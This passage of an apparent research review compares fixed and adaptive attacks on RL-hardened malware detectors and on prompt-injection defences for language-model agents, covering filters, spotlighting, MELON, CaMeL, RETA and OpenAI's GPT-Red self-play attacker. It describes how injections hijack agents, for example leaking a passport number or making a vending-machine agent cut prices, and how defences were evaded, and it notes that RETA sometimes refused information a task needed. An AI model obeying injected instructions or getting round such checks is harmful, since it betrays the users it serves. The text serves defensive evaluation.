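Training proceeds in rounds. A reinforcement-learning agent edits reports of malicious programs one step at a time and earns a reward as the detector becomes less confident that they are malicious. Each attempt ends when the report evades the detector or the agent runs out of edits. The detector then trains on a mixture of original and edited reports, with the edited ones still labelled as malware, and a new agent learns from scratch to evade the updated detector. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues replaced the agents because old ones often failed against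 the retrained detector, so reusing them would have made it look more robust than it was.

After 15 rounds they trained a final agent on reports that neither the detector nor earlier agents had seen. The hardened Go programs failed this kind of test against a fresh adversary. The table gives the share of reports that got through. One detector separates malware from harmless programs, and the other identifies the malware family. The attacker could make about as many edits as an average report has entries (about 1,000), or twice as many.

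| Detector | Edits allowed | No hardening | Gradient-based training | AutoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | 1,000 | 73.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Malware or harmless | 2,000 | 80.2% | 71.8% | 1.6% |
| Malware family | 1,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Malware family | 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Attack success fell steadily over the rounds, and most runs followed the same course despite different training settings. Accuracy on unedited reports stayed at about 99%. Gradient-based training, the standard method for image classifiers, barely helped. It calculates which small changes to the input would most mislead the detector, but many of those changes could not occur in a working program, so much of the training was against impossible attacks.

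AutoRobust seems to have succeeded where the Go defences failed, partly because its detector came to rely on evidence that was harder to disguise. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used a tool that identifies which parts of a report led to each decision. The original detector relied heavily on files, whose names an attacker can easily change. After retraining, files mattered less. For the detector that identifies malware families, the most important entries became the system functions, the one category the attacker could not replace.

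The test also covered only three malware families, chosen because they show their malicious behaviour without an internet connection. A detector that has to recognise thousands of families may not find such dependable evidence for each one.

### What the guarantee covers

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let the attacker's reward *R* be 1 if a report gets through within the allowed number of steps and 0 otherwise. A detector is *p-robust* if it withstands the best possible attacker with probability *p*. Since *R* is always 0 or 1, its average equals the attacker's success rate, so for the best possible attacker

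E[R] = 1 − p.

This holds for any detector and any set of edits that keep the program working, but it is close to a restatement of the definition. The hard part is finding the best possible attacker. As with other trained attackers, the agent's success rate gives only a lower bound on 1 − *p*. If the agent succeeds 1.6% of the time, the detector is at most 98.4% robust. If the agent never succeeds, the bound is *p* ≤ 1, which is true of every detector. The evidence for robustness is instead that the final agent trained extensively and still almost never succeeded.

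The guarantee also covers only the listed edits. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues exclude changes to source code, arguing that attackers who modify the finished program are a more realistic threat. But they also count malware authors, who normally have their own source code, among the adversaries. An author could remove a revealing action or carry it out through a different system function, and the theorem covers neither change.

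Another limitation is that the agents edited reports, not programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a prototype to confirm that real programs could produce the same kinds of changes, and checked a few cases manually. Running every edited program in the sandbox would have taken about seven years of computing, while editing the reports directly took 45 hours. This shortcut favours defenders, who can train on an edited report without building working malware that would produce it.

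### Random edits as a baseline

A high success rate against an unhardened detector may be weak evidence of what the attacker learned. McFadden and colleagues, including Tsingenopoulos, rebuilt the AutoRobust environment with public data and compared trained agents with one that chose its edits at random. The random agent was already a strong attacker. Trained agents could do better, but much of their performance came from the set of edits available to them. Giving an agent access to the detector's internal state did not reliably help.

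The random agent is a fixed adversary. Because it succeeded, the 74% to 100% success rates against the unhardened detectors would need a random agent for comparison before they could be attributed to learning. Those detectors were very fragile, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that as few as ten edits were often enough to evade them. However, even a random attacker has an advantage over a single blind attempt if it can keep editing and stop as soon as the detector lets the report through.

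The near-zero rates after hardening are less affected, since the final agent had every opportunity to learn and still failed. It is unclear how much the learned attackers contributed to the defence, because Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did not train a detector on random edits for comparison. Lucas and colleagues found that random edits made poor training material, but they used a different type of detector and constrained the edits more tightly.

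The missing baseline is a common problem. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 15 did not clearly show that the trained agent did better than was possible in its environment without learning, and another 18 showed this only partly.

### How adaptive real attackers are

Lucas and colleagues gave their attackers complete access to the detector. Real attackers rarely have that access, and there is a longstanding dispute about whether they would use it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that there is abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms. The team included researchers from Meta, Norton and universities.

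Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines published cases of supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from a MITRE collection, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. Outsiders cannot see a deployed model's parameters, and the system isn't designed to answer their queries. The paper considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model the most practical attack.

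This is good evidence that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, but it doesn't show that their behavior is fixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could adapt without gradients by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best. Malware authors were also adapting long before machine learning. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues give the example of new variants within a malware family, which help attackers evade detectors based on signatures and fixed rules.

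For most organisations, a realistic attacker makes simple changes to the malware, checks whether they work, and moves on to an easier target if they don't. Testing a detector only on old malware underestimates this attacker, while testing it against someone with full access to the model may overestimate them.

### When adaptation becomes cheap

Language-model agents may change this, because they can do the trial and error cheaply. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had become much more common since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

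The NCSC found that these attacks were faster and more persistent but exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. These findings support Apruzzese and colleagues' view that defenders should worry about simple attacks first.

But the NCSC also said the agents search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. That makes them adaptive, even if they use only old techniques. A human intruder might give up after a few techniques fail, but an agent can try all the rest.

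If each disguised program costs an attacker *c* to produce and independently has a probability *s* of getting past the detector, the attacker spends *c*/*s* on average for each success. Hardening the detector so that *s* falls from 90% to 5% raises the cost per success from about 1.1*c* to 20*c*, an 18-fold increase. An agent that makes each attempt 18 times cheaper cancels that increase.

Real attempts are not independent, and a program that fails in one disguise may fail in every similar one. Defenders can also study failed attempts. The NCSC considers present tools noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. A defender who notices the first ten failures can change the detector before the eleventh attempt, so how much the attacker saves depends on how quickly the defender reacts.

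These reports cover break-ins of all kinds and don't show how often agents rewrote malware to get past a detector. AI's offensive capability is also changing quickly, so what attackers did in the autumn is a weak guide to what they will be able to do next year. On 1 December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

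### Ordinary drift and deliberate evasion

A detector can get worse over time even if nobody tries to evade it. Software companies release new programs, operating systems change, and criminals take up new kinds of malware for reasons unrelated to detection. Researchers call this *concept drift*. McFadden and colleagues distinguish it from adaptation by an adversary and warn that either can make a system fail while its test scores still look good.

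The hardening experiments can't show how quickly this happens, because they tested detectors on new disguises but not on malware from later years. All of Lucas and colleagues' programs first appeared in 2020, and the malware in the AutoRobust experiments dates from 2017 to 2020.

Freezing a detector and testing it on newer files would measure the total decline in its performance, but not how much is due to drift and how much to deliberate evasion. If the detector starts flagging more harmless programs, drift is the likely reason, because their developers are usually not trying to fool it. Missed malware is harder to interpret, since a new family may get through because it works differently or because its author tested it against the detector first.

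A better control would be a second detector of similar design, trained on the same data but never released. Attackers cannot test their programs against it, so its decline should mostly reflect drift. Suppose both detectors initially catch 96% of malware, and a year later the unreleased one catches 88% and the released one 80%. Drift would then explain about 8 points of the released detector's 16-point decline, and adaptation the other 8.

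That estimate would probably understate adaptation, because detectors trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, as the Go programs did. A disguise made to fool the released detector would sometimes fool the private one too. Comparing several private detectors of different designs would give some idea of how large this effect is.

A detector's performance after retraining can also help distinguish drift from deliberate evasion. If the detector recovers after training on recent files and then declines slowly, drift may be enough to explain the loss. If its performance falls sharply soon after each update, mainly on programs from attackers who can test against it, that would point to deliberate evasion. Regular retraining can keep up with slow drift, but against an attacker who tests every new version, the defender also has to limit what the attacker can learn from each test.

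## Prompt-injection defences tested with fixed and adaptive attacks

Disguised malware must still run, which limits how its author can change it. But someone attacking a language model uses ordinary text, which they can reword in any way that keeps its meaning.

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an outsider plants in material a language model will read, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry. Injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can act through software tools. If a user asks an agent to summarise an email, for example, text in the email might get the agent to send the user's passport number to a stranger. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. A model should usually refuse a jailbreak, but an agent that reads an injection should ignore it and finish the user's task.

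Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting, for example, marks the untrusted passages, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after them. Filters are separate programs, often small language models, that look for signs of an attack in the incoming material or in the model's response. Fine-tuning trains the model itself on attacks paired with safe responses. A few defences depend on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times, since those calls probably came from the untrusted material.

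### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had run into the problem with fixed tests years earlier, when studying images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting such images, using attacks designed around each detector. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues did the same to thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The designers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks, but the attacks were weak, so their tests still overstated robustness.

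### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Carlini, Tramèr and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper that tested 12 defences for language models. It describes four kinds of attack. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, sees how the defended system responds and revises the most promising attempts. Gradient-based attacks, which the researchers found unreliable, use the model's internals to calculate which words to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own results. In a search attack, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts. In the fourth kind, a person works by trial and error.

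The automated attackers had generous conditions. The reinforcement-learning attacker was given the part of each paper that explains the defence, and its score was calculated using the probabilities the model assigned to particular outputs. The search attacker had access to the filters' confidence scores and could make up to 800 queries per test case.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a prompt optimised to stop jailbreaks, and in every case against two fine-tuning defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The table compares the search attack with AgentDojo's standard fixed template on defences meant to protect agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents handle office and travel tasks. Each figure is the share of about 80 test cases in which the attack succeeded.

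| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
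| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The row without a defence is the control. On Gemini, the search attack's success rate was 70 percentage points higher than the fixed attack's even with no defence to adapt to, so a similar rise in the Spotlighting row is little evidence about Spotlighting itself. The fixed test had already shown that Spotlighting barely helped on this model. PIGuard lowered attack success by about 30 points in both tests, which stopped every successful attack in the fixed test but less than a third of them in the adaptive one.

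The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a fixed test would have given any defence a perfect score. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, reports the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeds only 0.3% of the time against the unprotected model. The adaptive column does show differences between the defences. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although it had no effect on Gemini. The 6-point difference between Protect AI and no defence is within the noise for a sample of this size.

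Fine-tuning also gave little protection against the search attack. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, cut the fixed template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack still succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 100% against the original Llama.

When the search succeeded against undefended Gemini, it took a median of 13 queries. Spotlighting raised the median to 14 and PIGuard raised it to 46, but PIGuard also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

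A small experiment tested how much an attacker gains from knowing about the MELON defence. On Llama, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when it had a full description, so most of the attack's success didn't depend on knowing the defence existed.

### People against the same defences

More than 500 people also attacked these systems in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but weren't told whether a defence was in place. On the 29 scenarios tried by both the contestants and the search attack, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people made separate attempts and the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%,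 and the other two did worse than the search.

The share of submissions that succeeded was much lower. Fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. By this measure, some defences look useful and others harmful. On the one task used to test it, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, also on one task, the share was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. These rates matter most to an organisation that can cut off a user after a few suspicious submissions.

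### Separating adaptation from attack strength

AgentDojo's template and the search attack differ in quality and number of attempts as well as in adaptiveness. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison. To control for an attacker's fit to one particular defender, it used the same attack methods in both conditions and changed only the system the attacker practised on. In the non-adaptive condition, the attacker practised on an undefended Gemini 2.0 and then used the resulting text against a defended one. In the adaptive condition, the attacker practised on the defended model.

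Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three automated attacks that tried to make Gemini copy a user's passport number into a shared calendar event. One attack searched through a branching tree of rewrites, another used a second model as a critic, and the third added random fragments of text. Each attack text was tried in 500 conversations that the attacker had not seen, and the success rate is the share in which it worked. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three attacks.

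| Defence | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model reviews its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
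| Classifier that sees the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Across 24 comparisons (eight defences, three attacks each), the adaptive version of the attack did at least as well as the fixed version in 16 and worse, sometimes much worse, in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make attacks harder to optimise without making the model safe. The attacker improves by following small changes in its score, and a defended model may return a score that is noisy or flat, so the search stalls even though a working attack exists. Security researchers have seen the same effect in image classifiers and call it gradient obfuscation.

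An attacker who knows about a defence can still use text written without that knowledge. The highest success rate such an attacker can achieve is therefore at least as high as the non-adaptive one, and a lower measured rate means the search failed to find the best attack. With only the adaptive test, an evaluator would have concluded that the classifier that sees the retrieved text stops 85% of attacks, but an attack that ignored the classifier succeeded 68% of the time. Evaluators should run both tests and keep the higher figure. Averaged over the eight defences, the best non-adaptive attack succeeded 54.8% of the time and the best adaptive attack 55.7%, but taking the higher figure for each defence raises the average to 65.5%.

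A similar failure stopped an adaptive test of *RAISED* (2026), a fine-tuning defence. The attacking program received no signal showing which attempts were better, so the paper rightly does not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness.

Neither of the two defences that held up best has to recognise an attack. The warning tells the model not to reveal private information, whatever the retrieved text says. The classifier in the last row doesn't receive the retrieved text and checks only whether the response makes sense given the user's request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that both may have succeeded partly because the test was simple. The attacker needed just one extra tool call, and the user never had a legitimate reason to share the data.

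### Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 and attacking it again

Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections. Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations, used their automated attacks to produce thousands of working injections, and paired each with a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They trained the model to imitate these responses and also used reinforcement learning. The training included attacks through email but none through the calendar, so the calendar tests measure whether the resistance carried over to an unfamiliar tool.

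Gemini 2.5 looked much safer than Gemini 2.0 on 1,799 prompts containing injections written for the older model. Attack success fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues then ran the attacks from scratch on Gemini 2.5.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
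| Random fragments | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Success fell by 47 percentage points on average, but most of the drop came from the attack that uses random fragments. The branching search, which writes ordinary sentences, still succeeded 94.6% of the time through the calendar. An attacker can choose its method, so this is the more relevant figure for the calendar. The 18% figure covered other tools and kinds of data, so the difference between 18% and 94.6% isn't an exact measure of adaptation. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this partly offset the training, since a model that follows instructions better can be easier to mislead.

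Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced the branching search's success rate through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, so the training contributed little to that result. The fresh attacks used the same methods that had produced the training data, so the model's performance against a different method is unknown. Some developers have since moved to training a model and its attacker together, as with GPT-Red.

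### How much the gap varies

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each of many defences with the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, an increase of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 11.5 points.

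Part of the increase may come from the choice of test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks, which require far more resources, ran on 40 that He and colleagues selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Undefended Qwen's worst result under fixed attacks was 46.2%, while one adaptive attack reached 57.5%. This rise of at least 11 points without any defence gives an idea of the size of the selection effect.

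On average across all the attacks, instead of just the worst one, the defences that did much worse against adaptive attacks were those that had learned to recognise the fixed ones. Fixed attacks succeeded against undefended Qwen in 33.3% of cases and adaptive attacks in 32.1%. Spotlighting hardly changed either figure. PIGuard cut the fixed figure to 3.3%, but the adaptive figure was 33.8%, no better than with no defence. With MELON, the success rate was 3.9% for fixed attacks and 20.8% for adaptive ones, and with MetaSecAlign it was 3.5% and 12.5%.

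He and colleagues also built their own defence, RETA, which trains the model to check before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. Another model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for succeeding and for using strategies unlike earlier ones. Six adaptive attacks against the trained Qwen defender succeeded in 2.9% of cases on average, about the same as fixed attacks. The strongest succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%). The same attack succeeded in 50% of cases against a defender that He and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on fixed attacks alone.

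Three successes in 40 is a small sample, and the test used small models. RETA also completed fewer of the users' tasks under adaptive attack than MetaSecAlign did (55.8% compared with 69.2%), partly because it sometimes refused to use retrieved information that the task required. RETA's result is still the best evidence among these studies that a fine-tuned defence can hold up against attackers it was not trained on.

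The underlying model can matter more than the defence added to it. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), the filter Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of plain harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 25.9% to 2.8%. The adaptive jailbreak AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98.0% of the time without the filter and 97.9% with it. Against Kimi K3, the same attack succeeded only 19.4% of the time without a filter and 16.6% with one. Le and colleagues' defence, which writes a new rule after each successful attack, lowered AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate to 17.8% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 10.4% against Kimi K3. Because this defence keeps changing during the attack, its results don't show how a fixed defence would perform.

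Defences can do worse on new tests even when the attacks don't adapt. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others. It also found that an attack that revises its strategy was more successful than fixed attacks against nearly every defence.

Fixed attacks have lost most of their value as a test of the newest models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks from the early benchmarks stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Injections collected from a human contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team then attacked with a group of cooperating agents that share notes, and still reliably misled models that had seemed robust. Every model tested was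 significantly less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack.

Their test also changed the attacker's goal from something harmful to a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. Kurakin and colleagues chose this to measure whether a model follows the right instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that normally refuses injections because they look harmful doesn't have that reason to refuse here, so the new success rates can't be compared directly with the old ones. The team also switched off the protections that Google adds around Gemini.

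### Learning or only more attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the benefit of learning from the benefit of having more attempts. In its 21 scenarios, an attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and retains the defender's earlier responses, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the others. The table shows the share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by the end of the first round and by the end of the last.

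| Defender | First round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Repetition alone could nearly explain Gemini's result. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 14% of contests if it had 15 attempts in each. So Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios, with the same limit of 15 attempts but no memory for the attacker. The attacker without memory won none of 36 contests and the one with memory won 13, so success in those scenarios depended on learning from failures.

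Successful attacks worked again in 67% of trials when replayed against the same model, but in only 12% against a different model. Success rates varied just as much between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up, Claude gave away a secret from its session in 38 of 60 contests and Gemini in 12. In another scenario, where the attacker invented an authority, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 contests and never against Claude. Adding a paragraph that told the defender to trust the original task over later additions stopped every attack in the invented-authority scenario but had no effect on how often the secret leaked.

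### Whether adaptive tests ask too much

Some researchers object that adaptive tests give the attacker powers it may not have. *RAISED* limits its claims to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model, because it treats specialising against one defence as an additional capability and a separate question. This accurately describes what a fixed test measures. Many attackers reuse attacks already in circulation, and even the researchers who broke the 12 defences consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

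Attackers can practise somewhere other than on the victim, which weakens the objection about unlimited attempts. In the Gemini study, the attacker made thousands of queries in preparation and then sent the same text to every user, so limiting how often each user's assistant can be contacted would not have stopped the attack. A highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce.

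A better objection is that the attackers had access that real ones may lack. The search attacker saw the filters' confidence scores, which a real filter needn't reveal, and the low transfer rate between models suggests that an attacker who can't practise on the same system loses much of its advantage. A company with a private defence may therefore be safer than the adaptive results imply while the defence stays private. But contestants with no description of the defences still got past them, and the branching search on Gemini saw only the model's output. It would be worth varying the attacker's access within a test, as Jain and colleagues did with the number of attempts. Success was still rising when they stopped at 15 rounds.

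### Limiting what an agent may do

All of these defences leave the agent free to act and try to stop it from being misled. The alternative is to restrict its actions so that a misled agent can do little harm. In the inspection game, this is like putting a lock on site B, so that the inspector can stay at A and lose nothing, however clever the attacker is.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this by planning which tools to use from the user's request alone, before it opens any untrusted material. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the plan has no step for sending one, and no wording in the email can add it. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out defences of this type because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of its scenarios.

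However, many useful requests can't be planned in advance. If a user says "do what my manager asks in her last email", the right actions depend on the email, so the system must either let the email influence its actions or fail at the task. He and colleagues left these defences out of their comparison because, on existing benchmarks, a fixed plan tends to make either the attack or the task impossible.

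Le and colleagues tested DRIFT, another defence that constrains tool use, and its effect on ordinary tasks varied widely between benchmarks. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success of fixed injections from 49.0% to 3.7%, while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell from 89.7% to 86.6%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 33.0% to 2.1%, but ordinary performance fell from 73.3% to 28.3%. One of the adaptive jailbreaks succeeded about half the time with or without DRIFT, because the harm in a jailbreak lies in the answer itself, which limits on tools don't prevent.

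Restrictions can also apply to what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that succeeded used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a secret is easier than detecting an attack because the developer knows the secret in advance. A similar check for bad advice or a subtly wrong summary would be much harder to write.

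Permissions are also difficult to set one action at a time. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine for an administrator, so a rule that judges steps separately would allow all three, even though together they amount to a ransomware attack.

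## Language models trained against attackers that learn

An agent with restricted permissions still needs a model that resists injections, because many useful tasks require reading untrusted text and then acting on it. Several teams now train such models against an attacker that learns at the same time. Some also trained the same model against a frozen attacker or a fixed set of attacks, so their results show fairly directly what a learning attacker adds.

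OpenAI has run the largest of these experiments. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI uses the attacker only internally.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red practises mainly on indirect injections, the kind hidden in material an agent reads, and on direct ones, which are chat messages that try to override instructions from the developer or the system. Most of the indirect tasks are OpenAI's ordinary training tasks for agents, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code, with an opening added for the attacker. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few minor files, and it usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. Each round of training has seven steps:

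1. The training program picks a task and a defender from a group of models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the agent to send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft. It has a limited number of tries.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
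5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two rewards are usually not exact opposites. If the defender ignores the injection but also abandons the user's task, both sides fail, so the defender can't do well by giving up.

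### What learning adds to search

GPT-Red revises its text during an attempt, and training changes how it approaches later attempts. Wallace and colleagues separated the effects of these two kinds of adaptation in a smaller experiment on direct injections. They trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model that wrote its attacks without testing them, a frozen model that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender.

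The defender trained with the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The comparison with the second attacker is more informative because that attacker was already adaptive. It searched for weaknesses in the current defender but began every attempt with the same skill. The learning attacker's advantage over it therefore comes from its training, not just from the chance to revise its attacks.

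The choice of test attacks may have widened this advantage. Wallace and colleagues scored the defenders on held-out collections of direct injections, most of which came from earlier runs of trained attackers. A defender trained against such an attacker may have already seen similar attacks during training. One collection came from people playing an online game, but the comparison averages scores across the collections.

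### Attackers that settle on one trick

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a defender that did not learn. These attackers became good at beating that defender but did worse against other defenders, and they were more likely to settle on one style of attack. The paper mentions this finding without giving the data.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender in a jailbreaking game. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender answers, and a separate model judges the result. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

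The likely reason is that the first tactic that works against a fixed defender keeps working. Once a learning defender has adjusted to a tactic, the attacker has to look for another. The Go adversaries also trained against frozen programs, and each explored only one or two kinds of fight.

But even a learning defender may not keep the attacks varied. In OpenAI's preliminary runs, an attacker trained through self-play with a single defender often ended up with a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths gave the attacker a reason to look for each one's weakness, as the varied opponents in AlphaStar's league did. In one run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them to individual defenders.

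This shows that a group of defenders can produce a more versatile attacker. The paper doesn't compare the robustness of defenders trained alone with that of defenders trained together, so it leaves open how much a defender gains from training in a group.

### GPT-5.6 and its training attacker

OpenAI built GPT-Red to make its products more robust, and GPT-5.6 was the first model to train on the finished attacker's injections. According to OpenAI's post *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red generated them after completing its own training. GPT-5.6 therefore trained on the output of a frozen attacker, unlike the defenders that learned alongside GPT-Red. That attacker had, however, become strong by training against many other models.

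GPT-Red is a demanding opponent. On a copy of the scenarios from a public contest, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. After practising on a simulation, it also took over a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on the contest scenarios by letting GPT-Red query the model and revise its attacks. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI added more detailed results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates for indirect injections as 3.77% for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. For direct injections, the rate for Sol was about 0.05%.

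The other tests used recorded attacks. Wallace and colleagues divided a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding from training. The table summarizes the results.

| Test | Did the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | Yes, by search | 3.77% of attempts succeeded (Sol) |
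| GPT-Red, direct injections | Yes, by search | About 0.05% succeeded (Sol) |
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks, held-out datasets and coding | No | Model resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | No | Model resisted 95.9% |
| Human contestants' attacks | No | Model resisted 100% |
| Known injections in search results and function calls | No | Model resisted 91.0% (Sol) |

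The rise in resistance to text that imitates the model's reasoning is large, since GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this type of attack, and later models trained on examples of it. But GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and Wallace and colleagues don't report results for the right control, a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

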